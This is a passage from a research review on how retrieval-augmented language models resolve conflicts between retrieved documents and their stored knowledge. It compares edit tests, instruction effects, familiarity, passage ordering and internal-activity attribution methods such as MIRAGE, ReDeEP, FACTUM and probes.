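The strict instruction produced a higher rate for every system, at every position and on every dataset. Averaged over all fifteen systems, the gap was between 10.9 and 13.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. This direction is expected, because the instructions call for different behaviour. The size of the gap matters when interpreting other edit tests, because two studies of the same model can easily differ by ten points if only one uses a prompt that tells the model to trust its documents. The exact wording mattered less, as the gap for two models stayed between 7.8 and 11.6 points with two rewordings of each instruction.

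Under the strict instruction, the API models adopted the foil in at most a quarter of cases, which looks low given that the instruction told them to follow even documents that seemed wrong. The remaining cases can't all be counted as answers from memory. Foil adoption is a weak score in this respect, because the main results do not separate answers that kept the original from refusals, hedged answers and other errors.

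The answer's position in the passage had a smaller effect. On TriviaQA under the strict instruction, the average misleading rate was 37.0% with the answer at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle, and the order was the same on the other datasets. In a closer check of two models with 300 questions each, only the higher rate at the end was statistically clear, and only under the strict instruction.

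The search agents adopted the foil most often, even when the instruction allowed them to prefer their own knowledge. Training them to answer from search results may have made them rely more on documents. But the test did not include the models the agents were trained from, and each system had its own set of questions because the systems could answer different ones beforehand.

Six annotators checked 1,000 of the edits, including 400 from additional tests with English and Chinese medical exam questions. Two people judged each edit separately, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 88.1% of the edits met all four requirements, ranging from 86.0% on HotpotQA to 91.5% on TriviaQA. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the approved edits, the average gap between the instructions rose from 12.3 to 12.8 points. They do not report how the misleading rate changed, so it is unclear how much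 the faulty edits affected it.

### Harmful override and useful correction

An instruction to trust documents might be worthwhile if it also helped models correct their own errors. Zhou and colleagues examined this in a separate audit of 500 TriviaQA questions, using compressed versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They measured *harmful override*, the misleading rate on questions the model answered correctly closed-book, and *useful correction*, the share of the remaining questions that the model answered correctly when given the unedited passage.

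| | Llama-3-8B soft | Llama-3-8B strict | Qwen3-8B soft | Qwen3-8B strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful override | 50.5% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 63.8% |
| Useful correction | 72.4% | 70.4% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

The strict instruction increased harmful override by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen, both statistically clear increases. It made no measurable difference to useful correction. This is plausible because the soft instruction also lets a model use its documents and calls for resisting them only on well-known facts. It therefore gives a model little reason to reject a document when the model can't answer from memory. Whether it is a fault to adopt a false statement from a source depends on what the user wants from the system, as discussed later.

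The audit also confirms that the edits caused the foil answers. On the same questions with unedited passages, the two models gave the foil in at most 0.3% of cases.

However, the misleading rates in the audit are much higher than those in the main experiment. On TriviaQA under the strict instruction, the same two models had average rates of 38% and 33% in the main experiment, compared with 64.5% and 63.8% in the audit. The audit used compressed models, different questions, shorter passages and other positions, any of which could contribute. It also accepted a question only if the correct answer appeared nowhere in the edited passage or the unrelated passages around it. In the main experiment, annotators found traces of the correct answer in 2.9% of the edited passages, but they did not check the other passages. If some of those contained the answer, the main results understate how readily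 the models follow an edit. Either way, misleading rates depend so much on how experimenters build the context that comparisons between studies are unreliable.

### Replacing everything familiar

Edit tests detect memory by checking whether the model still gives the original answer. Memory could also help a model understand a passage without supplying the answer, for instance if familiar people and places make the text easier to follow. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing nearly everything familiar in a passage with invented names and new numbers, so that the model had no remembered answer to give.

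They started with the introductions of 100 documents on well-known subjects and wrote 12 questions for each. A language model drafted the replacements, and human annotators reviewed them. Rules kept each text consistent. For example, if the original had 9 injured and 5 dead for a total of 14 casualties, the new numbers also had to add up. The annotators broadened descriptions that would identify the original subject, such as "the greatest sprinter". Each document had ten invented versions. One question is how many years passed between the liberation of "Velanthor" in 1938 and the formation of the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949.

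Both versions require the same reasoning, but all nine models did worse on the invented one. On questions that need calculation or inference and whose answers change with the text, their accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Over all questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

Yet the models almost never gave the original answer. Tighidet and colleagues call the share of errors that repeat the original answer the *shortcut rate*, and it was between 1.0% and 3.2% for the reasoning questions. An invented name might not prompt a model to recall the original fact, so they also ran a test that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The shortcut rate for the four models in this test was still no more than 3.2%.

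An ordinary edit test would therefore have missed most of this effect, since it detects reliance on memory only when the model gives the original answer. The effect may not come from remembered facts, however, because strange names may be harder for any reader to keep track of. A comparison with real but obscure names would help separate the two explanations. Tighidet and colleagues found no clear link between how often names appeared in one model's training data and how much accuracy the model lost.

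They also tried replacing only some of the entities, which leaves familiar names in new and contradictory relations. Most models were least accurate when 50% to 80% of the entities were invented, and slightly more accurate when all of them were. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.9% at 80% replacement and 92.3% at 100%. These gains were all under one percentage point and may be due to chance, but the pattern would fit the idea that replacing only some entities creates conflicts that replacing all of them avoids.

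### From edited sources to unedited ones

Users of a RAG system want to know where its answers come from when the documents are unedited. An edit test gives only indirect evidence of this, because the contradiction between the edited document and the model's memory may itself change how the model produces its answer.

Changing what a source says can show that a model's answer depends on the source, but not whether the original answer came from the source or from memory. Suppose the original documents name Berlin and the edited ones name Munich. One model recalls "Berlin", checks it against the documents and switches to their answer if they disagree. Another takes its answer straight from the documents without recalling anything. Both answer "Berlin" with the original documents and "Munich" with the edited ones, although the first used the original documents only to confirm what it remembered.

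The reverse error can occur when a model that normally copies from its documents rejects an edited one because the foil is absurd. Its unchanged answer then makes it look as if it had relied on memory all along. Repeating the edit with several foils of varying plausibility, such as Munich, Hamburg and Bonn for the capital of Germany, would help to distinguish reliance on memory from rejection of an absurd foil. If the answer changes with each foil, the model clearly depends on that part of the document. If the answer stays the same only for the least plausible foils, their implausibility is the more likely reason.

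The rates also apply to a narrow selection of questions. Most edit tests use questions with a short answer, such as a name, date or number, and closed-book filtering keeps only those the model already answers correctly from memory. But people often use retrieval for questions the model is less likely to answer from memory, about recent events, private files or obscure details, and many of the resulting claims are explanations or comparisons that a single swap can't reverse. A misleading rate of 22% on quiz questions means that, where the model had answered correctly from memory, 22% of the edits replaced that answer with the foil. It doesn't measure how often the model takes its ordinary answers from its documents.

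## When a source contradicts memory, what decides which one wins?

Experiments with contradictory documents have produced very different results. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models tested by Longpre and colleagues ignored the document 47% of the time, often keeping the answer they had learned in training, while models tested by Xie and colleagues followed a fluent passage 96% of the time. The paper's explanation is that the passages in Longpre's study were less coherent.

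Neither figure summarises the original paper well. Longpre and colleagues do not report the 47% figure. Their model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after an edit, and their model trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. The memorisation ratio also depended heavily on the questions. For the Natural Questions model, it was 29.5% on training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. On familiar questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion.

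The 96% probably comes from ChatGPT's result on PopQA, a set of simple questions about people, places and creative works. When two passages contradicted its answer, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7%. Across the eight models Xie and colleagues tested, the ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, it reached 44.9% for one small model, Vicuna-7B.

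Coherence explains part of the difference, since Xie and colleagues got both kinds of behaviour from the same models by changing only the passages. But *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) used the same kind of name swap as Longpre and colleagues and reported memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. Its model had trained with several passages per question instead of one. So a clumsy swap doesn't always make a model rely on memory, and how the model learned to use passages also matters. Longpre and colleagues found that the ratio rose when fewer of the training passages contained the answer, presumably because the model then had less reason to use them.

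### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata argues that many studies disagree because they put models in different situations. In one, the model is given a single document and nothing prompts it to produce its own answer from memory, so the quality of the document should matter most. In another, the model has already given its own answer, and the outcome should depend on how well it has memorized the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use, and this should override everything else.

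To test the account, Jeripity Venkata took 450 PopQA questions, with 150 each about little-known, moderately known and well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. For each question, software picked a random foil of the right kind and put it into a one-sentence "document". For the film *Supercock*, which Gus Trikonis directed, the sentence named David Nutter as the director. Five models answered the questions closed-book and then in several other conditions:

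- *Alone*: the false sentence comes directly before the question.
- *Reminder*: the same message first tells the model what it answered earlier.
- *Commitment*: the model's closed-book answer appears as its own earlier reply in the conversation. The next message announces that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and repeats the question.
- *Own knowledge*: the prompt tells the model to use its own knowledge and warns that the document may contain errors.

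The last condition covered 100 of the questions, and the models also answered these under the opposite instruction, to use only the document. There were 9,970 model calls in total. The table shows how often each model gave the foil.

| Model | Alone | Reminder | Commitment | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
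| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it 100% of the time. Telling them to use their own knowledge cut this to between 6% and 71%, the largest effect in the study. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither the document's answer nor the remembered one. Judging by the results for each popularity group, the range over all answers is 5% to 63%, and about half of Gemini's answers matched neither option. So Gemini's low rate of following the document doesn't mean that it nearly always answered from memory.

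The evidence that commitment matters is weaker and comes only from this one study. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document about 14 percentage points less often after committing to an answer, but Gemini hardly changed, and Llama resisted no more than it did with a simple reminder. DeepSeek's rate fell the most, but a quarter of its answers in this condition matched neither option. The condition also includes an announcement that the new source disagrees, which could make a model more cautious even if it had never answered the question before. A control with the announcement but no earlier answer would separate the two effects.

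### Well-known facts

Models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. In the commitment condition, Claude followed it for 95.3% of little-known subjects and 71.7% of well-known ones. The rates were 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama, 64.4% and 43.4% for DeepSeek, and 96.0% and 94.5% for Gemini. When the sentence appeared alone, only Llama showed a large difference. In discussing the risk of misinformation, Jeripity Venkata mistakenly gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, which overstates how often the model was misled about them.

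Models may remember facts more firmly if they met them more often in training, or they may not have known many of the facts about obscure subjects in the first place. They answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly closed-book, and the study kept the questions they got wrong. A model that was only guessing has little memory of the fact to weigh against a document that disagrees. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem for the memorisation ratio.

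Jeripity Venkata also warns that some of the random foils were impossible. One sentence made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named the film-maker John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008, decades after his death. A model is more likely to detect such errors when it has stored more facts about the subject, so absurd foils could exaggerate the effect of popularity.

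To check this, Jeripity Venkata inspected the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence when it appeared alone. Llama had the correct answer in memory for most of them, and a minority had impossible foils. Removing all 60 made the link between popularity and resistance in the commitment condition about half as strong (0.156 instead of 0.338 on a scale from 0 to 1), but it was still statistically clear. This probably overcorrects, since most of the 60 were cases of real resistance.

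Other studies also find that models resist contradicting sources more when the subject is familiar. Xie and colleagues kept only questions on which a model had a stable answer, so ignorance is less likely to explain their result. When they gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, its memorisation ratio was about 80% for the most popular subjects, compared with 65% overall.

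Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with medical exam questions. Llama-3-8B answered 583 of 1,000 English questions correctly closed-book, but only 412 of 1,000 Chinese ones. Under the strict instruction, it adopted the foil for 41.7% of the English questions it had answered correctly and 48.9% of the Chinese ones. Qwen3-8B answered more of the Chinese questions correctly and adopted foils slightly less often in Chinese. However, the two sets contain different questions, so their difficulty may also have contributed.

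Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open-weight models a false sentence, such as "London is the capital of Poland", and then asked for that country's capital. They covered 218 countries and estimated how familiar each one was from how often its name appears in ordinary text. In 17 of the 31 models, answers clearly came from memory more often when the country was familiar.

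The effect was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the study's word counts poorly match what these models read in training. A simpler possibility is that, with this form of question, the two models gave the remembered capital too rarely (0.0% and 2.1% of the time) for an effect of familiarity to show. Testing them with a wording that produces more answers from memory would help check this.

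The evidence that familiarity makes models more resistant to contradicting sources is fairly good, but the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. It is less clear whether facts that change often are easier to override. Jeripity Venkata found that the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, made no difference. But PopQA consists mostly of facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, and the count covered edits to the whole entry, not to the fact in question.

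### Several passages

Retrieval systems usually return several documents, and some may agree with the model's memory. Xie and colleagues varied how many passages supported the remembered answer and how many contradicted it. These are the memorisation ratios for two of their models on PopQA:

| Supporting passages | Contradicting passages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
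| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Both models tended to follow the majority, but a single passage supporting GPT-4's remembered answer was enough to bring it back to that answer about half the time, even when two other passages contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The models may also have favoured the supporting passage for its wording, because in the test with one passage on each side, it was an explanation the same model had written earlier.

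This contrast between one-sided and mixed evidence is central to the three-situation account. Jeripity Venkata presents it partly as a disagreement between Xie and colleagues and a paper by "Augenstein et al.", but both findings come from the study by Xie and colleagues. The reference given for "Augenstein et al." leads to that same paper.

The order of the passages mattered a lot for some models. With one passage supporting the model's memory and one contradicting it, Llama2-7B had a memorisation ratio of 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. PaLM 2 similarly favoured the later passage, ChatGPT slightly favoured the earlier one, and order had little effect on GPT-4.

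Xie and colleagues also reduced a passage to a bare answer with no explanation. ChatGPT chose the answer that contradicted its memory 56.7% of the time when both passages were complete, but only 18.8% when the contradicting passage was a bare answer. Shortening the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. A model can therefore readily accept a bare answer when it is the only evidence, but still choose a full passage over it when given both.

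### Repetition and wording

Repeating a claim can make a model more likely to adopt it, even though repetition adds no evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues put the false sentence into the prompt twice, every size of Pythia, an older family of open models, preferred the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compared repeating a contradictory passage with adding an explanation of why it contradicted the model's belief. On tasks that called for using the passage, repetition worked about as well or better. A RAG system that retrieves several copies of one press release might therefore give the release's claims more weight than they deserve.

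The usual evidence on the number of passages is harder to interpret. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* found less memorisation with more passages, but its models also received more passages in training. The reduction could be due to the number of passages the models were given when answering or to the change in training.

Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. This raised the share of answers that followed the context in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. Some of the effect of coherent passages may also come from length or repetition, because such a passage is longer than a single sentence and can repeat the false answer.

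One test of length left the false sentence unchanged and inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between it and the question. For one Pythia model, the share of answers that followed the false sentence rose from 29% to 93%. In many newer models, the same text lowered the share, by up to 39 points. Length alone therefore can't explain why coherent passages worked in every model, although it may contribute in some. Comparing a passage that states the false answer once with an equally long one that repeats it would show how much repetition contributes.

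The study's most extreme result came from changing the wording of the question. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0% of the time when asked a plain question and 95.0% of the time when the prompt instead ended with a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of".

The models received plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, and "Of course" suggests that a well-known fact will follow. A user asking a chatbot may see much smaller effects. Rewording the instructions in RAG-Stress had little effect, but every version told the model to prioritize the same source. It is well established that prompts can change which source a model follows, but the 95-point swing from a short introductory phrase comes from one study.

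### What the task asks for

Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and varied the task the model performed with them. They took questions with more than one documented answer and, for each one, found the answer a model consistently gave. They then paired each question with a passage supporting that answer, a passage supporting another documented answer, or a rewritten passage supporting an absurd one. In their example, a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact. A plausible contradiction attributes them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

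When the task called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its own answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed. When the task was to copy out a sentence that answered the question, contradictions made little difference to any of the six models tested.

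These results fit poorly with the near-perfect obedience that Jeripity Venkata found in GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. The newer models may follow such instructions better, but the tests also differ. Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and used a single sentence with a random foil, which makes the document easy to dismiss. Sun and colleagues used full passages and had the models explain themselves before choosing from four options. Their plausible contradictions also had real support, so a model that switched to one may have had good reason to, even though the task counted the switch as an error.

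The task or instruction is the best-supported factor. Stricter instructions raised foil adoption for all fifteen systems in RAG-Stress, by 11 to 14 points on average, and Jeripity Venkata's instructions changed the result by 29 to 94 points. When Sun and colleagues varied the strength of their instructions, the models' accuracy changed, but the same kinds of passage remained hardest for them.

There is also good evidence that plausibility matters, mainly when a model is free to use its memory. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers in passages with ones of the wrong type, such as a person's name instead of a date. On questions like those in its training data, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time when a name had replaced a number or date. But in tasks where Sun and colleagues told models to use the passage, plausible contradictions had no consistent advantage over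 absurd ones.

Conflicts with memory can also affect the scoring. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether answers agreed with an expected answer. In one case, the expected answer was that people can treat a toothache at home. The tested model agreed but also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed less with people (κ = 0.79) than people did with each other (κ = 0.90). A study that uses such a judge may therefore undercount answers that follow a false document.

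### 98% in one test, 20% in another

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, frontier models told to trust their documents often did not follow them, which suggests that instructions alone don't decide the outcome. On TriviaQA under the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 adopted the foil in about 20% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13% to 19%, depending on where the answer appeared in the passage. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the false sentence more than 98% of the time with no instruction.

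The two tests differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Jeripity Venkata, document alone | Zhou and colleagues, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the foil | One bare sentence | One edited assertion in a passage |
| Other documents | None | Several unedited passages |
| Questions counted | All | Only those the model answered correctly closed-book |
| Instruction | None | Trust the documents, even if they seem mistaken |
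| Requested answer | No set format | A short phrase or name |
| Counts as following | The answer matches the foil | The answer matches the foil but not the correct answer |

The closed-book filter can't explain most of the gap. In the reminder condition, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly closed-book, Gemini for 96.2% and Claude for 93.2%. Only Zhou and colleagues told the models to trust the documents, which should have made the gap smaller. The model versions also differed, but a difference of more than 75 points between such closely related models would be surprising.

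The other documents are a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues edited only one passage, so some of the others may still have contained the correct answer. Xie and colleagues found that one supporting passage was enough to move GPT-4 from mostly following the contradiction to mostly resisting it. The absence of such passages could also help explain why models adopted the foil more often in the separate audit in RAG-Stress, which used only contexts without the correct answer.

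The form of the evidence could also matter. An edited passage may contain details that fit only the original answer, whereas a single sentence contains only the claim. When a user states that David Nutter directed a film and then asks who directed it, the model may take the question as a request to repeat the statement. This is less likely when the claim is in a numbered document.

Scoring may also account for some of the gap. A chatbot without a length limit could reply that the sentence names David Nutter as the director, but that the director was actually Gus Trikonis. Zhou and colleagues would not count this as following the document. Jeripity Venkata looked for matching text in the answers and does not explain how answers naming both people were scored. If such answers counted as following the document, the 98% could include many replies that corrected the error. Rescoring the saved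 answers would settle this without rerunning any model.

For the other explanations, the same models should answer the same questions with the same plausible foils, after a closed-book filter. The experiment would vary three things independently:

- the evidence for the foil: a bare sentence, a coherent passage, or an edited original passage;
- the other documents: none, unrelated passages, or passages that state the correct answer;
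- the instruction: none, strict, or soft.

This gives 27 combinations. Each answer should fall into one of five groups: foil only, correct answer only, both, refusal, or something else. If foil adoption stays near 20% only when other passages state the correct answer, competition between documents explains most of the gap. If it stays low for edited passages even when they are the only evidence, the edits are the more likely cause. If even the bare sentence produces low adoption once answers naming both options are counted separately, much of the original 98% was probably due to scoring.

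## Can reliance be read from the model's internal activity?

Removing or editing a document changes the model's input, which may change how the model reaches its answer. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead measure its internal activity while it answers from unedited documents. Some of these measurements predict fairly well whether the documents support an answer. Others predict whether the answer was available only in the documents or only in memory. None of these measurements has a known accuracy when a document and the model's memory both contain the answer, because researchers have no independent record of which one the model used.

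### Copying and recall

A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called its *hidden state*, and every layer adds two updates to it:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information between tokens, so information from a document can reach the answer only through attention. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and researchers think these layers supply much of the knowledge stored during training.

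Comparing the sizes of the two updates doesn't cleanly separate reliance on the document from reliance on memory. A feed-forward layer can recall "Berlin" while the model processes the word "Germany" in the question, and attention can then carry "Berlin" to the answer. A feed-forward layer also processes what attention has just copied, so a large feed-forward update may come from processing a document rather than recalling a fact.

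### Tracing a word to a passage

MIRAGE, a method that Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, works in two steps:

1. For each token in the answer, compare the model's predictions at that position with and without the documents. Keep the tokens for which the predictions differ most.
2. For each of these tokens, find the token the model would have preferred without the documents. Then compute which document tokens most affect the choice between the two, and cite the documents that contain them.

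The first step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical:

shift = KL(predictions with documents ‖ predictions without documents)

The second step uses a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in a document token's input would change the result:

influence of a document token = size of the gradient of [p(chosen token) − p(alternative token)]

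Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on a small multilingual model, using 1,144 combinations of question, document and answer in five languages. MIRAGE's results matched human labels 86.7% of the time when they set its threshold using other labelled examples, and 83.4% when they derived the threshold from each answer alone. The results of an entailment model given machine translations of the same texts matched the labels 84.2% of the time.

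The human labels recorded whether each document supported the answer. The entailment model did about as well as MIRAGE, even though it had no information about how the answer was produced. The test therefore shows that MIRAGE finds supporting documents, but not that it finds the ones the answering model used.

MIRAGE's first step is also a removal test, so it has the same difficulty with facts the model remembers. Suppose again that "Berlin" has a probability of 0.95 with the documents. If its probability without them is 0.30, the shift is about 0.96, treating all other answers as a single outcome. If the model remembers the capital and the probability without documents is 0.93, the shift is only 0.003. MIRAGE would then probably not cite a document for "Berlin", even if the model had read the answer there.

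A newer method, ARC-JSD, does not use gradients. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence of the context at a time and measure how much the model's predictions for its original answer shift. They report better accuracy than earlier methods, with less computation, on three question-answering datasets. Like other leave-one-out methods, it can miss the model's reliance on a fact that two sentences state, because removing one sentence leaves the other in place.

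### ReDeEP

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure copying and recall separately so they could detect hallucinations, by which they mean answers that contradict accurate retrieved passages or add claims the passages don't support.

For each attention head, they take the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention and average their final hidden states. The *context score* is the similarity between this average and the final state of the answer token:

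context score = cosine(average state of the most-attended context tokens, state of the answer token)

For each feed-forward layer, they convert the hidden state into a prediction of the next token, once before the layer's update and once after it. The *parametric score* is the difference between the two predictions, measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence:

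parametric score = JSD(prediction before the update, prediction after the update)

The detector averages both scores over the answer and combines them, using the heads and layers most closely associated with hallucinations:

hallucination score = Σ α · parametric score − Σ β · context score

where α and β are positive weights fitted to the data.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones. Parametric scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated answers. Sun, Zang and colleagues concluded that hallucinations arise when feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge and the model loses what its attention heads copied.

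The detector was tested on RAGTruth, where people had marked the unsupported and contradictory parts of each answer. Its accuracy was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The better of two versions reached 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. The Ragas support check, which reads only the text, reached 0.73 for Llama-2-7B, so most of the detector's performance on that model can be achieved without examining its internal activity.

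A high context score is also weak evidence of copying. If a model recalls "Berlin" while attending to a passage that mentions Berlin, the two states may be similar even though it copied nothing.

### FACTUM

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about stored knowledge. In *FACTUM* (2026), they had two Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents and cite one document per sentence. They then measured four quantities at the moment the model wrote the citation number:

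- *Contextual alignment* is the similarity between the citation token's final state and the document tokens it attends to, weighted by attention.
- *Attention to the first token* is the share of attention that goes to the very start of the input. Dassen and colleagues think models use this token when combining information.
- *Parametric force* is the length of the feed-forward update, ‖v_ffn‖.
- *Pathway alignment* is cosine(v_attn, v_ffn), which is positive if the attention and feed-forward updates point in similar directions.

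Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each cited document supported its sentence. On a sample of 100 judgments, its agreement with human judges was κ = 0.68. A classifier using the four scores reached an AUC of 0.715 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.737 for the 8-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, the classifier caught 69% of the bad citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were bad.

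Parametric force was higher for correct citations in both models. In the smaller model, the two updates were also more closely aligned for correct citations, but in the larger one, the best classifier associated correct citations with less alignment. Dassen and colleagues conclude that strong recall helps when the model coordinates it with what it reads, and that this coordination changes with model size.

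The evidence for a change with model size is weak. The other two classifiers for the larger model associated correct citations with more alignment, as in the smaller model. Dassen and colleagues also used all of the smaller model's components but only the 25% of the larger model's components that correlated best with the labels, so this selection could have produced the difference.

### Can both findings be right?

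The findings about stored knowledge conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things.

| | ReDeEP | FACTUM |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens measured | The whole answer | The citation number |
| Feed-forward contribution | Change in the predicted next token | Length of the update |
| What counts as an error | The answer has content that the passages contradict or don't support | The cited document doesn't support its sentence |
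| Source of the labels | People | Llama-3.1-70B |

Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. Parametric force was higher for correct citations in models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, while ReDeEP found the opposite pattern in a model with 7 billion.

The task probably matters more. When Dassen and colleagues applied ReDeEP's two scores to citations by Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was only 0.54 to 0.61, depending on the classifier. A citation number such as "2" isn't a fact the model could have learned in training, so a large feed-forward update there may have little to do with recall. It could reflect how confidently the model chooses between documents. An update can also be large without changing the model's token predictions much, which raises FACTUM's measure but barely affects ReDeEP's.

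FACTUM's labels record only whether a source supports the claim, so it can't distinguish a faithful citation from a correct but unfaithful one. This allows another explanation for the link between strong recall and correct citations. If models cite well-known facts more accurately, the two would occur together even when the citations were post-rationalised. Dassen and colleagues argue that correct citations also need grounding in the documents, but in the larger model, contextual alignment was inconsistent across the classifiers.

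A fairer comparison would compute both studies' scores on the same answers, once for the words of each claim and once for its citation number. It would also separate facts the model can recall without its sources from those it can't.

However, FACTUM's result may not be robust enough to need much explanation. *Réévaluation de FACTUM*, a replication Semmar and Sanjuan presented in 2026, concludes that the trends largely reproduce on Llama models. But its AUCs are much lower than FACTUM's, at 0.57 for the smaller model and 0.53 for the larger. For two Ministral models they were 0.50 and 0.48, no better than guessing. On the larger Llama model, a simple measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own citation did better, at 0.60. The replication isn't decisive, because its implementation differed and three of its tables give nearly identical baseline figures for different models.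 Still, FACTUM's score lost most of its predictive power when another team computed it, so it isn't ready to be used to warn readers.

### Training a classifier to recognise the source

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its hidden states. Unlike the scores above, it doesn't require a theory of which component does what. Training it requires examples where we already know whether the answer came from the retrieved text or from memory.

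*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) obtained them from conflicts. It gave models false statements and labelled each answer by whether it followed the statement or the model's memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that such a probe may learn how a model resolves conflicts instead of where its answers come from. They built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source is available at a time:

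1. Ask the model to name a person, place or other entity from a Wikipedia passage without showing it the passage, using three different prompts.
2. If any prompt produces the name, remove every mention of it from the passage, so that the model must answer from memory.
3. If none does, leave the name in the passage, so that the model must answer from the context.
4. End the passage with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and record the hidden states as the model continues.

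Their main probe blends the hidden states h_l of all the layers and applies a linear classifier:

p(from memory) = σ(w · Σ_l a_l h_l + b)

where training sets the layer weights a_l, the vector w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. The table shows how well the probe worked at the first token of the answer. The figures for AttriWiki and the contradictory statements are macro-F1 scores, which give both sources equal weight, and the others are accuracies.

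| Test | Sources available | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki, new articles | One | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| SQuAD questions with their paragraphs | Context | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.996 |
| WebQuestions without documents | Memory | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.991 |
| Contradictory statements | Both | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.793 |

The wording of the passages explains some of the AttriWiki result, since classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68. The probe clearly adds information beyond the wording. It also did better on contradictory statements than the earlier probe, which scored 0.64 to 0.76 even though it was trained on conflicts.

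In the first three tests, however, the model used the only source available, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the answer appears in the context. The contradictory statements are a stricter test, because both sources were available and the label came from the model's answer. The drop to about 0.8 may partly reflect the different prompt format.

Brink and colleagues checked for this shortcut by pasting the correct answer into an unrelated paragraph, for questions the model could answer from memory. The probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to guessing. Some of the attributions counted as errors may be correct, because a model can pick up an out-of-place name from an unrelated passage, as in the planting test. When the paragraph and the model's memory both contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context.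 The probe could be measuring reliance accurately, or it could be responding to the answer's presence in the paragraph. The test has no labels to distinguish these explanations.

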